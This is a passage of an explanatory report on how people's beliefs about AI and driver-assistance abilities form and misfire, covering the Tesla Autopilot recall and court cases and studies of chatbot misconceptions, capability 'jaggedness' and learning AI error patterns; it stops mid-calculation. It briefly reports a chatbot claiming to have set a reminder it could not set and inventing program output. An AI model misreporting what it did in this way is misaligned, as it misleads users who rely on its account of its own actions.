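An experiment can avoid this problem by changing people's beliefs while keeping the car the same. Körber, Baseler and Bengler did this in a 2018 German driving simulator study, which Singer and Jenness describe. Participants read an introduction that either raised or lowered their trust in a simulated Level 3 car. Those who read the trust-raising version looked away from the road more, responded more slowly when the car suddenly handed back control in a dangerous situation, and were more likely to crash. This is better evidence than crash files that expectations can cause crashes, but the study used a simulator and a car that lets the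 driver look away, which a Level 2 car does not.

### The recall and its effect

Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 cars with Autopilot in December 2023. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), Tesla said it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis but was recalling the cars to resolve the investigation. It also acknowledged that Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse" in certain circumstances.

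The remedy was a software update that made visual alerts more prominent and Autosteer simpler to switch on and off. It also added checks on the driver when Autosteer was in use away from controlled-access highways or near traffic lights and stop signs. Drivers who repeatedly failed to stay attentive would eventually lose access to the feature. These measures are mostly meant to change how drivers behave, regardless of what they believe about the car.

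NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 of the cars, or 98.8%, have the update. It is much less clear whether the update made drivers safer. NHTSA opened a new inquiry in April 2024, on the day it closed the original investigation. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 further crashes of the same three types, along with concerns from preliminary tests of updated cars. Tesla had also told the agency that part of the remedy worked only if the owner opted in, and that a driver could easily reverse it.

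The crash counts from before and after the update are hard to compare. NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of these types between August 2022 and August 2023, or about 17 a month, against 20 in the later period of about four and a half months. But NHTSA did not present the 20 as a complete count, and some cars received the update later than others. A fair comparison would also need to account for how many miles drivers covered with Autopilot on before and after the update.

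NHTSA is also investigating "Full Self-Driving," a more capable Tesla system that still requires driver supervision. In March 2026, the agency moved the investigation to a stage that can precede a recall. The investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles and concerns poor visibility and the effectiveness of the system's warnings, according to Mexico Business News' *Tesla Probe Closed by NHTSA After Software Updates*.

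### Tesla's defense and the Florida verdict

Tesla holds that the driver is always the operator of a car with Autosteer on. Its recall report states that drivers must keep their hands on the wheel, watch their surroundings and intervene when necessary. Tesla also says there that Autosteer, when used without the separate city-streets feature, is intended for controlled-access highways, and that the car warns drivers when conditions may limit the system.

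The naming experiment partly supports this defense, because almost every driver in it understood that they had to watch the road. But many of the AutonoDrive drivers overestimated the car despite receiving accurate instructions, so a warning may not be enough.

Tesla publishes crash rates for driving with and without Autopilot. According to NHTSA, these figures typically measure miles driven per deployment of an airbag or similar device, but airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes. Tesla can also miss severe crashes if the car has no mobile signal or the impact damages its antenna. Drivers are supposed to use Autosteer mainly on controlled-access highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so a lower crash rate with Autopilot would not by itself show that the system had made driving safer.

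In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Miami jury considered Tesla's responsibility for an April 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend (Insurance Journal, 2026).

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and the rest to Tesla. It awarded $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages against the company, according to Electrek (2026). Tesla had argued that it should not be blamed for a distracted driver, and that the jury had been misled by hearing Elon Musk's statements about Autopilot. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed.

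In July 2026, while the appeal was pending, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that favors free enterprise, filed a brief supporting Tesla. The group argued that McGee had ignored repeated warnings and admitted to looking down, speeding and disregarding traffic signals. It also noted that a Florida appeals court had rejected punitive damages against Tesla in a similar case in 2025, *Tesla v. Banner*.

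The Miami jury found that the way Tesla designed and released Autopilot had helped make inattention possible, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. That could be true even if the driver knew exactly what the system could do, so the verdict does not establish that a mistaken belief caused the crash.

A California lawsuit concerned a driver who died in 2023 when his Tesla Model S hit a parked fire truck with Autopilot on. The plaintiffs' lawyers argued that the name Autopilot and Musk's public statements had misled consumers about the system's abilities. A judge allowed the misrepresentation claim to proceed, but Tesla settled before trial, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). No jury therefore decided whether the marketing had shaped what the driver believed.

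### California's case over the names

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car makers and dealers, brought a separate case over Tesla's advertising of its systems. In December 2025 the department adopted an administrative judge's conclusion that Tesla had broken state law by using "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" in its marketing (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). According to Electrek (2026), the judge placed Tesla's naming in "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers."

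The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars for 30 days, but the DMV instead gave the company time to change its marketing. By February 2026 Tesla had stopped using the Autopilot brand in California and had clarified when "Full Self-Driving" needs supervision, which let it avoid the suspension, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Avoids California Sales Halt Over Autopilot Marketing* (2026). heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling* reports that Tesla has also sued to overturn the ruling, arguing that the ruling unfairly portrays the company as a fraud.

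In October 2026, a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let California buyers sue Tesla as a group over its self-driving claims, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The buyers said Tesla had led them to believe that its cars could fully drive themselves. Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that the court found no proof that all of them had seen the same statement on Tesla's website about the cars' hardware.

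## Where do people's beliefs about AI abilities come from?

Car makers tell buyers which tasks a driving system can handle, but a chatbot's text box accepts any request, so users often have to guess what the chatbot can do. They draw on their experience with other software and other people, on what companies tell them, and on the chatbot's own answers.

### Habits from older software and other people

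Many people think an AI system works like a conventional program. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) describes a survey in which only 39% of respondents knew that AI systems learn to write from huge amounts of text. Another 33% thought programmers had written rules for how to write, an answer older people tended to choose, and 23% thought people had typed in answers to millions of questions. A program that follows fixed rules usually treats similar inputs alike. Someone who expects this of an LLM may try one question and assume the LLM will handle similar ones equally well.

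Saßmannshausen and Wagener (2026), in *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI*, argue that people apply mental models from conventional technology and human teamwork to generative AI, and that both misdescribe it. Chat logs contain possible traces of each. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, searched 11,429 conversations involving Python code for requests that assumed an ability the assistant lacked. The conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 with a free assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This assistant could only read and write text, and could not open web pages, run code or remember earlier conversations.

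An LLM picked out likely cases and the researchers checked them by hand. They found 450 conversations with at least one such request, and a few had more than one:

| What the user seemed to assume | Example | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| It can read web pages | "look at this website, it shows how to create lag in mlforecast" | 221 |
| It works as a calculator | "compute the integral of x^(-1/3) from 0 to 27" | 85 |
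| It can run code | "can you run the above code and test if it works" | 84 |
| It can produce images, sound or other non-text output | "draw a picture for function gauss(0,1)" | 62 |
| It remembers earlier conversations | "do you remember our last convo?" | 8 |
| It can act on the user's computer | "copy the code to my clipboard" | 7 |
| It knows about the latest software | "Migrate ths code to the latest openai api" | 6 |
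| It obeys system commands | "clear" | 5 |

Typing "clear" to wipe the screen is a habit from older programs. The user who wrote "i have code that you and i were working on earlier" seemed to expect the AI to remember past work as a colleague would. But nobody can tell from the logs where a user's beliefs came from, and some users may have picked theirs up from other chatbots. OpenAI, for instance, began offering code execution with GPT-4 to paying customers in 2023.

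A request is also weak evidence that the user believes the assistant can fulfill it. Some users may have been testing the assistant, and 79 of the 450 conversations looked like possible coursework, which a student might paste in without considering whether a chatbot could do it. But the LLM that screened the conversations probably missed some cases, so 450 is a minimum.

### What the assistant tells users about itself

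The assistant often did not correct these assumptions. Using an automated word search, O'Brien and colleagues found explicit statements such as "I cannot" in only 30.7% of the 450 conversations, though the search would have missed vaguer acknowledgments. In other cases the assistant added a caveat, offered a Python script instead of the requested result, or made the result up.

One user asked for a reminder to call someone in two days, and the assistant said it had set one. Another asked which of eleven numbers added up to 389. The assistant gave a script and its supposed output, which included two numbers that were not on the list. A third user wanted to compare two files. The assistant asked the user to attach them, but when the user asked how, it said it could not receive files.

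Users seemed to learn most from failures they could see. The assistant explicitly refused in 62.9% of the conversations where someone wanted an image or other non-text output, and no user made such a request in a second conversation. It did so in only 25.3% of the conversations where someone assumed it could access the web, and 18% of those users assumed this again in another conversation. A text-only assistant can invent the contents of a web page much more easily than it can fake a picture.

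Refusals alone do not explain this pattern. The assistant refused calculations about as rarely as web access (25.9%), yet only 9% of users repeated that request in another conversation. Users who got a refusal may also have switched to another tool, in which case the logs would contain no repeat request even if they had learned nothing. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that products state outside the chat what they can do and, especially, what users often wrongly assume they can do.

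### Machine, tool or companion

Companies and the media also describe AI in ways that suggest what it can do. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested three such descriptions on 470 US adults without specialized knowledge of AI. Participants watched one of three videos or none. One presented LLMs as machines and explained how they generate text, another presented them as tools and covered the tasks they suit, and the third presented them as potential companions with intentions of their own. The videos each lasted less than five minutes and shared the same narrator, introduction and conclusion.

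Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they thought LLMs had each of 40 mental capacities. Those who saw the companion video gave higher ratings for cognitive capacities such as remembering and reasoning (5.00, compared with 4.47 for everyone else) and for emotional ones such as having intentions (2.15, compared with 1.62). Ratings for physical capacities such as feeling tired hardly differed. The overall effect remained when Chen and colleagues left out the five capacities mentioned in the companion video, so viewers had inferred abilities they hadn't been told about.

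Believing that an LLM has more of a mind did not mean trusting it more. The companion group reported less trust in LLM output than the group that saw the tool video (4.31 against 4.77). In a follow-up, Chen and colleagues asked 604 new participants to answer eight factual questions with the help of an invented LLM called Theta. The companion video again raised ratings of mental capacities, but participants who saw it gave the same answer as Theta 76.58% of the time, compared with 75.83% for those who saw no video, a difference that was not statistically significant. The questions were low-stakes trivia, so the result may not hold for someone who asks a chatbot for emotional support.

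Attributing a single trait to an AI can also shape people's other beliefs about it. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, a set of preregistered experiments (2025), found that prompting people to think of an AI as autonomous or sentient made them perceive more of a mind in it and see AI in general as more threatening.

### Answers that sound right

When people cannot check an answer, they may judge the system by how consistent the answer is. In Chen and colleagues' follow-up, half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half of the explanations contradicted themselves. Errors and contradictions were independent, so a contradiction did not indicate whether the answer was right. One question was whether people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal. Some participants read that they can, and then that the area bans diving.

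Participants gave the same answer as Theta 85.15% of the time when its explanation was consistent and 62.33% when it was not. They agreed no more often when Theta was right (70.70%) than when it was wrong (79.72%), and the difference could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues had chosen questions that most people could not answer, so a contradiction was one of the few signs that an answer might be wrong. People don't have that sign when an LLM makes a mistake without contradicting itself.

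The machine video made viewers somewhat more alert to contradictions, and they agreed with only 57.05% of the inconsistent answers. It had no comparable effect on their agreement with consistent answers, which were just as likely to be wrong.

People also respond to an answer's style. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, cites studies in which human-like interface features changed how accurate people thought the system was. Lin also cites research that found users confuse generating an answer with searching for one. A user who makes that mistake may take a fluent paragraph for a summary of something the system has just looked up.

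### Knowing how a system works

Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) found in *From Use to Oversight* that trying to correct these mistaken beliefs by explaining how the system works may backfire. They asked 48 people with little knowledge of AI writing assistants to write a cover letter in up to 20 minutes. When participants pressed a key, an assistant suggested up to five ways to continue the text. The researchers had it insert a spelling or grammar mistake into two of every five suggestions. Half of the participants first watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained how it generated and filtered its suggestions.

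Rismani and colleagues expected the longer video to make people better at catching mistakes. People who watched it did understand the system better and found it easier to use. But they accepted more flawed suggestions relative to the length of their letters, and their finished letters contained more errors. The letters were otherwise of similar quality. The researchers suggest that understanding the system may have made participants trust it too much.

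The evidence for this is thin. Every participant noticed that the assistant made mistakes, so none believed it was flawless. The analysis of accepted suggestions was exploratory, and the share that were flawed did not differ significantly between the groups. Native English speakers made up 67% of the group that watched the short video and 42% of the group that watched the long one. Rismani and colleagues found no significant effect of native language, but with 48 participants they could easily have missed one. In their pilot study of eight people, the result was reversed, with flawed suggestions making up 22% of those accepted after the short video and 11% after the long one.

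Still, the longer video taught viewers how a program produces sentences, but not which sentences will be wrong. Researchers use "mental model" for both kinds of knowledge and for others. *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a review of 88 studies that asked people about their mental models, found that researchers define the concept inconsistently and measure it in many ways. Chen and colleagues measured beliefs about an LLM's mind, O'Brien and colleagues inferred beliefs about its features, and Rismani and colleagues tested knowledge of its workings. None of these researchers asked people which answers they expected to be right, the belief that Bansal and colleagues compared with a system's error boundary.

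### Expecting AI to save time

People also decide whether to use AI based on how much time they think it will save. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied this belief in three preregistered experiments with 2,691 participants. The tasks took less than five minutes, and the easy ones were as simple as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medalist.

In the first experiment, people said they would use AI for 33% of the tasks, while a separate group that could choose freely used it for 47%. In the second, one group predicted how long the tasks would take, and another completed them either alone or with a chatbot running GPT-4o:

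| | Alone | With AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Actual | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

The actual saving was small enough to be due to chance. On the easy tasks, AI made people ten seconds slower. Participants had predicted their own speed well but underestimated how long it takes to use a chatbot. On average they spent 48.7 seconds writing the prompt and 37.6 seconds on the response, even though 41% of the prompts were copied from the instructions.

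These expectations do not seem to come from experience with human helpers. When Yu and colleagues asked people to imagine help from another, highly intelligent participant, those people predicted it would save only about 11 seconds. In an experiment with 1,237 people, *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) likewise found that participants overestimated the speed of working with AI but not with another person. They did find the tasks less effortful with AI, which could be a good reason to use it even if it saves no time.

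Using AI did not correct the belief. In the third experiment, Yu and colleagues had some participants do two tasks with AI and others do two alone, then let everyone choose whether to use AI on two easy tasks. Those who had started with AI used it for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone, and were less inclined to agree that working alone was faster. A control group that had done no earlier tasks used AI about as often as those who had started alone, which suggests that using AI raised the rate.

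Yu and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which use and overestimation reinforce each other. But they measured the later choices only minutes after the first tasks, so some participants may have just continued as they had started. The participants were also online survey workers with little at stake. A wrong belief about speed, though different from one about accuracy, can still add to the risk by leading people to give AI more tasks.

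### Judging AI by older or weaker versions

People can also expect too little of AI. According to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described two groups who talk past each other. One formed its view from free or outdated models and their mistakes. The other uses the latest models professionally and sees them reorganize entire codebases or find security vulnerabilities on their own.

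Users may not know which kind of model they have tried. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that in April 2026 ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than OpenAI's best. He thought many people would assume the opposite, because an AI that can hold a spoken conversation seems like it should be the smartest one. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, whom Willison (2026) quoted in February 2026, said that 90% or more of ChatGPT users do not pay.

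Slogans can also lower expectations. Lin discusses the claim that LLMs are "just autocomplete." Developers do first train these models to predict the next piece of text, but a finished product may also search the web or run code and use the results in its next step. The training method is therefore a poor guide to what the product can do.

Polls give only a rough idea of how common low expectations are. YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?* (2026) surveyed 1,110 US adults in July:

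| Questions that require | AI is better than humans | AI is worse than humans |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 44% | 18% |
| Complex reasoning | 33% | 28% |
| Creativity | 25% | 37% |

Gallup (2026) found that 29% of Americans think AI is better than people at helping students with homework or studying, up from 26%. This was the only task in the survey for which that share had risen.

Neither poll shows how many people underestimate AI, because one respondent might take "AI" to mean a free chatbot and another might take it to mean the most capable model. YouGov also found that people who use AI a lot rate it more highly. Infrequent users may be judging it by old or weak versions, but people who already think well of AI may also use it more. The experiments by Yu and colleagues suggest that using AI can itself inflate expectations.

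A correct belief can also become outdated. A WildChat user who accepted in 2023 that the assistant could not open links or run code was right about that assistant. If they now assume this of every chatbot, they will paste in web pages and run code themselves even when the system can open links and run code.

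## Why is it hard to learn where an AI will fail?

Even users who ignore advertising have to guess from a few answers how an AI system will handle other questions, because nobody can try them all. People make the same kind of guess about each other. A colleague who can solve calculus problems can almost certainly add, and one who struggles with addition is a poor choice to do the accounts. These guesses work because human abilities tend to build on each other in a familiar order. AI abilities often don't follow that order, a pattern researchers call a "jagged frontier", after a phrase from a 2023 field experiment with management consultants.

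### What people infer from one answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan's *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) offers a way to measure how such guesses affect an AI's results. A standard test gives every model the same questions. In everyday use, people choose the questions, partly based on what they think the model can do. Vafa and colleagues therefore define a model's performance in use as a sum over all possible questions:

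Σ h(x|f) · t(x, f(x))

Here x is a question, f is the model and f(x) is its answer. The term t(x, f(x)) is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The term h(x|f) is the share of the user's questions that are x, and it depends on f because people ask different models different things. Performance in use can therefore drop because the model gives worse answers, or because people ask it more of the questions it is worse at answering.

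In their example, one model can do arithmetic and nothing else. A second model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. After trying both, a user correctly concludes that the first model can only do arithmetic, and wrongly concludes that the second can do all three. If the three kinds of question are equally common, the results are:

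| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Right | Right |
| Single-variable calculus | Wrong | Wrong |
| Multivariable calculus | Wrong | Right |
| Score on a test of all three | 33% | 67% |
| What the user asks it | Arithmetic | All three |
| Score in use | 100% | 67% |

The second model is at least as good on every question, yet it scores lower in use. Vafa and colleagues prove that such a reversal is possible whenever one model correctly answers every question that another does, provided neither is always right or always wrong. The proof does not show how often people's actual choices cause a reversal.

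A user may also be better off with the model that scores lower in use. For every right answer from the first model, the user gets two right answers and one wrong one from the second. The second model is better for the user if a wrong answer does less harm than a right one does good, as might be the case for homework that a teacher will check, but worse if a wrong answer could injure someone.

To find out how people generalize, Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgments from online participants. Each time, the participant estimated how likely an LLM was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard test collections, covering subjects such as law, literature and logic puzzles.

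For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the LLM's answer to one did not change how people expected it to do on the other. When people did change their minds, the changes were fairly predictable. The researchers trained a small language model to predict from the two questions whether a person's belief would change. Given one pair that changed a belief and one that did not, it picked the pair that did about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method based only on whether the LLM had answered correctly. It also predicted that people would react more to wrong answers than to right ones. For example, a right answer to a basic question about color would do little to raise expectations for a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer would be more likely to change them.

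Some of these inferences were mistaken. Participants who saw an LLM correctly calculate an economic quantity became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic. But Llama-2 (70B), an LLM released by Meta, got the arithmetic wrong even though it got the economics question right. It also correctly tracked the players' positions in one question about a soccer team but failed on another with almost the same wording.

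Vafa and colleagues then used their trained predictor to estimate what people would expect of eight LLMs, and compared these expectations with the LLMs' actual answers. For each question, the score was

y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 if the LLM was right and 0 if it was wrong, b is the person's estimated belief that it would be right, and α is the extra weight on wrong answers. Each value of α corresponds to a user who relies on the LLM only above a certain level of confidence, which is α/(1 + α). With α at 1, the user needs to be 50% confident, and with α at 99, the user needs to be 99% confident. The researchers rescaled the average scores to run from 0 to 1. Four of the eight LLMs scored as follows:

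| Confidence the user needs | 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 0.494 | 0.396 | 0.390 | 0.388 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, had the best score when mistakes mattered little and the worst when they mattered most. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

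At 99%, however, the best and worst of the eight LLMs differ by only 0.013. At that setting, the score is close to the average doubt people had about the questions that the LLM got wrong. A score of 0.38 therefore means that people gave the LLM roughly a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. This was true of all eight LLMs, so people would have had trouble spotting the failures of any of them.

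These are estimates of what people would believe after seeing a single answer, and the study did not observe anyone choosing tasks for an LLM. The eight LLMs also date from 2023, and today's models make far fewer mistakes on questions like these.

### Where current models still surprise people

The best current models still fail at some things that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

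Part of this drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with its mistakes falling at random, would get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. When one success in four tries was enough, the top five models succeeded on every group of related prompts, so they could do these tasks but not reliably. The drop still matters for anyone who tests an AI by trying it out, because a user who gets a right answer to one prompt may get a wrong answer to a similar one.

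The benchmark cannot show how often users run into such failures, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries and a failure would look absurd. They found that 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so someone who uses a chatbot only for text would probably see fewer of these failures.

Even when users see a failure, they may misjudge its cause. *TuringSpace* (2026) examined how leading models fail at interactive visual puzzles like those websites use to tell people from bots. Misreading the screenshot caused 57.1% of the failures. Some puzzles required the model to predict how an object would look after being rotated, folded or cut, and 35 of the 63 failures on these also came from misreading the picture. Someone who saw such a failure might conclude that the model reasons badly about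 shapes. They might then avoid asking it about shapes described in words, which it may handle well, and keep trusting it to read other pictures.

How hard a task is for people is sometimes a useful guide to how well an AI will do it. *FlowBench* (2026) compared people and models on questions about the positions of objects. People got 87.2% right on questions such as which object is closer, but 71.3% on questions such as how many objects are near another. GPT-6 Astra also did worse on the second kind, dropping from 94.2% to 85.6%. A user who relied on human difficulty to predict the model's results would have correctly expected a drop, but overestimated its size. The comparison is rough because people and models answered different sets of questions.

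The tasks that AI fails at also change over time. The SimpleBench team used to advertise its test of everyday reasoning and trick questions as one where ordinary people still beat the best models. Nine people averaged 83.7%, compared with 81.9% for Claude Fable, the top model at the time. The team has since crossed out its claim that people beat every model. A user who learned from such tests that AI falls for trick questions may need to change their mind.

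Users also can't tell from high benchmark scores which jobs a model can do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of benchmark results.

### Why a better average can still leave surprises

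*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, by the economist Joshua Gans (2026), offers one explanation of how a system can perform well on average and still disappoint its users. It compares an AI's knowledge to a bridge. The pylons are tasks the AI has mastered. The spans between them are tasks where it has to guess from what it knows nearby, and longer spans are less safe.

Suppose the spans alternate between 2 and 8 meters. An engineer who averages them gets 5 meters. But someone walking across covers 2 of every 10 meters on a short span and the other 8 on a long one. The average span under the walker's feet is therefore

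0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters

Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. If the walker considers an average span above 6 meters unsafe, the bridge looks safe by the engineer's figure but unsafe from the walker's experience. A benchmark that weights every area of knowledge equally would have the same flaw as the engineer's figure, because users spend more of their time in the larger gaps.

Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 meters. The engineer's average falls to 2.5 meters and the walker's to 3.4. But the walker still spends 80% of the journey on the longer spans, so the walker's average is still 36% higher than the engineer's. Gans uses this example to explain why surprising failures persist while benchmark scores rise.

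This explanation is about how uneven the AI's abilities are, not how often it fails. A more capable AI makes fewer errors that exceed any fixed tolerance, so surprises will remain common only if users expect more of the AI as it improves, or give it work in which smaller errors matter.

#### What it is worth to know the weak spots

In the full model, tasks lie along a line, and the AI knows the right answer at randomly scattered points. The average distance between these points is 1/λ, so a higher λ means that the AI knows more. The correct answer changes unpredictably from one task to the next, and the AI estimates it from the nearest known points on either side. If those points are at a and b, the expected squared error for a task at x is

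σ²(x) = (x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

The error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them. Its average over a gap is one-sixth of the gap's length. Because the points are randomly spaced, the typical task falls in a gap twice as long as the average one, so the expected error is 1/(3λ) instead of 1/(6λ).

Gans sets the value of a perfect answer at 1 and the value of not using the AI at 0. Error reduces an answer's value by σ²(x)/q, where q is higher when errors do less harm. A user who cannot tell the AI's strong areas from its weak ones should use it only if q is at least 1/(3λ). At that threshold, using the AI for everything is worth no more than not using it at all.

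Suppose another user has the same AI and the same stakes but knows how reliable the AI is on each task. According to Gans's formulas, this user would rely on the AI for about 62% of tasks and gain about 0.34 per task, or about a third of what they would gain if every answer were perfect. That entire gain comes from knowing where the AI is weak. The advantage shrinks as the AI improves, because fewer tasks are worth avoiding.

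#### What the result depends on

Gans assumes that users' tasks are spread evenly along the line, regardless of where the AI is strong. But developers train LLMs on what people have written, and users probably ask about many of the same subjects. If most tasks fall where the AI is strong, users will encounter fewer long gaps than Gans's model predicts, and a benchmark could make the AI look worse than it is in everyday use.

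The size of the effect also depends on how uneven the gaps are. If the points were evenly spaced, the engineer's average and the walker's would be the same. Developers can make the gaps more even by working on an AI's worst areas, which Gans thinks becomes more valuable relative to general improvement as models get larger. But if benchmarks weight all gaps equally, developers get as much credit for filling a small gap as a large one.

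Gans also asks how quickly a user could learn an AI's weak spots by testing it. He imagines a careful user who always tests the kind of task they are least sure about and then applies the result to similar tasks. This user has few kinds of task to test if they fill in the same form every day, but many if they ask open-ended questions. Gans's theorem limits how much uncertainty can remain after a given number of tests. It therefore guarantees a minimum pace of learning and does not rule out a faster one, although Gans calls it a "speed limit" on learning. The theorem does not prove that people learn slowly about open-ended tasks, though this is plausible.

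### Which patterns of error people can learn

Bansal and colleagues studied this kind of learning with the game described earlier, in which players earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation and lost 16 for accepting a wrong one. An AI named Marvin labeled a series of objects as defective or not. The correct labels were random, so players could learn to predict when Marvin would be wrong but not to judge the objects themselves. If they did not trust a recommendation, they could use a "compute" option that was always right but earned nothing.

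Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting every label earned nothing on average. To make money, players had to find the error boundary. For example, if Marvin was wrong only about blue squares, a player who noticed could accept all the other labels and earn an average of 3.2 cents per round.

In tests by Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, summarized in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), players found it easier to learn a boundary that involved fewer features. They also did better when Marvin always failed on the affected objects than when it failed only sometimes.

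LLM users rarely have either advantage. Questions to a chatbot can differ in subject, wording, length and many other ways, so a simple rule like "wrong about blue squares" may not exist. LLMs also fail inconsistently. *EarthRecord* (2026) had 12 models answer each of 226 questions about satellite images three times. Each of the six leading models got between 11 and 28 questions right on some tries and wrong on others. GPT-6 Luna, the least consistent of the 12, did so on 100 questions.

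Marvin's players had two other advantages. They found out after every round whether Marvin had been right, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about history or tax law may never learn that the answer was wrong. They also saw many mistakes. A more accurate AI does less damage, but it gives its users fewer chances to learn where it fails. A user who catches every mistake will see ten in about 50 answers if the AI is 80% accurate, but will need more than 300 answers if it is 97% accurate.

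There is little evidence about how people learn more realistic patterns of AI errors. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that few earlier studies have compared different patterns.

### Do mistakes on easy tasks put people off?

If people judge AI as they judge each other, a mistake on an easy task should reduce their reliance on it more than a mistake on a hard task would, because it suggests the AI will fail at harder tasks too. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested this with 577 US adults and an AI tool that draws diagrams from written instructions.

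Participants first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams. Each group saw one, three or five mistakes, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. For each new diagram, participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, which earned them 50 cents if it produced the intended diagram. The researchers drew a random price, and participants who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under these rules, it makes sense for participants to bid what they think using the tool is worth.

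Participants bid less the more mistakes they saw the tool make, averaging 27 cents after one mistake, 24 after three and 21 after five. Whether the mistakes were on easy or hard diagrams made little difference. Bids averaged 23 cents after mistakes on easy diagrams and 25 cents after mistakes on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.161).

Bids were also only 6 cents lower when the tool made five mistakes in ten instead of one. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had just seen, and who cared only about average winnings, would have bid 20 cents less, 25 cents instead of 45. Participants had to write the instructions themselves, and doubts about their own skill may have lowered bids in every group.

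Anthis and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing whether an AI's pattern of errors matches what people expect from how clearly people can see the pattern. Unlike a person, a calculator is superb at arithmetic and useless at conversation, but people rely on it because they know exactly what it does. In the experiment, the mistakes were concentrated at one end of the difficulty scale and participants saw the diagrams in order of difficulty, so both patterns may have been easy enough to see that the unexpected one did not bother people much.

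This remains a guess, because the experiment did not vary how clear the pattern was. Average bids also cannot show whether participants had learned which diagrams to avoid. Someone who had seen mistakes on simple diagrams might have bid less for simple ones and more for complex ones, leaving the average the same. The type of mistake may have affected beliefs more than bids. Participants who had seen mistakes on easy diagrams lowered their general opinion of AI's usefulness more than those who had seen them on hard ones (p = 0.036).

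### When an update changes what users have learned

A user who has worked out where an AI fails may have to start again when its developer updates it. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, a doctor uses a system that predicts with 95% accuracy whether a discharged patient will return to the hospital. After a year, the doctor has learned to trust its advice about elderly patients. The developer then replaces the system with one that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor still trusts the advice about these patients and may not catch the new mistakes.

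Bansal and colleagues call an update *compatible* if the new system is right on every case the old one got right. They tested the effect of compatibility by updating Marvin halfway through a game of 150 rounds, raising its accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some players, the update only removed errors. If Marvin had been wrong about all blue squares, for example, it might now be wrong only about small blue squares. For others, the update also introduced errors on objects that Marvin had got right.

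A calculation with the game's payoffs shows how much this could matter. Suppose a player has learned to reject Marvin's labels for blue squares, which make up 20% of the objects, and keeps doing so after the update:

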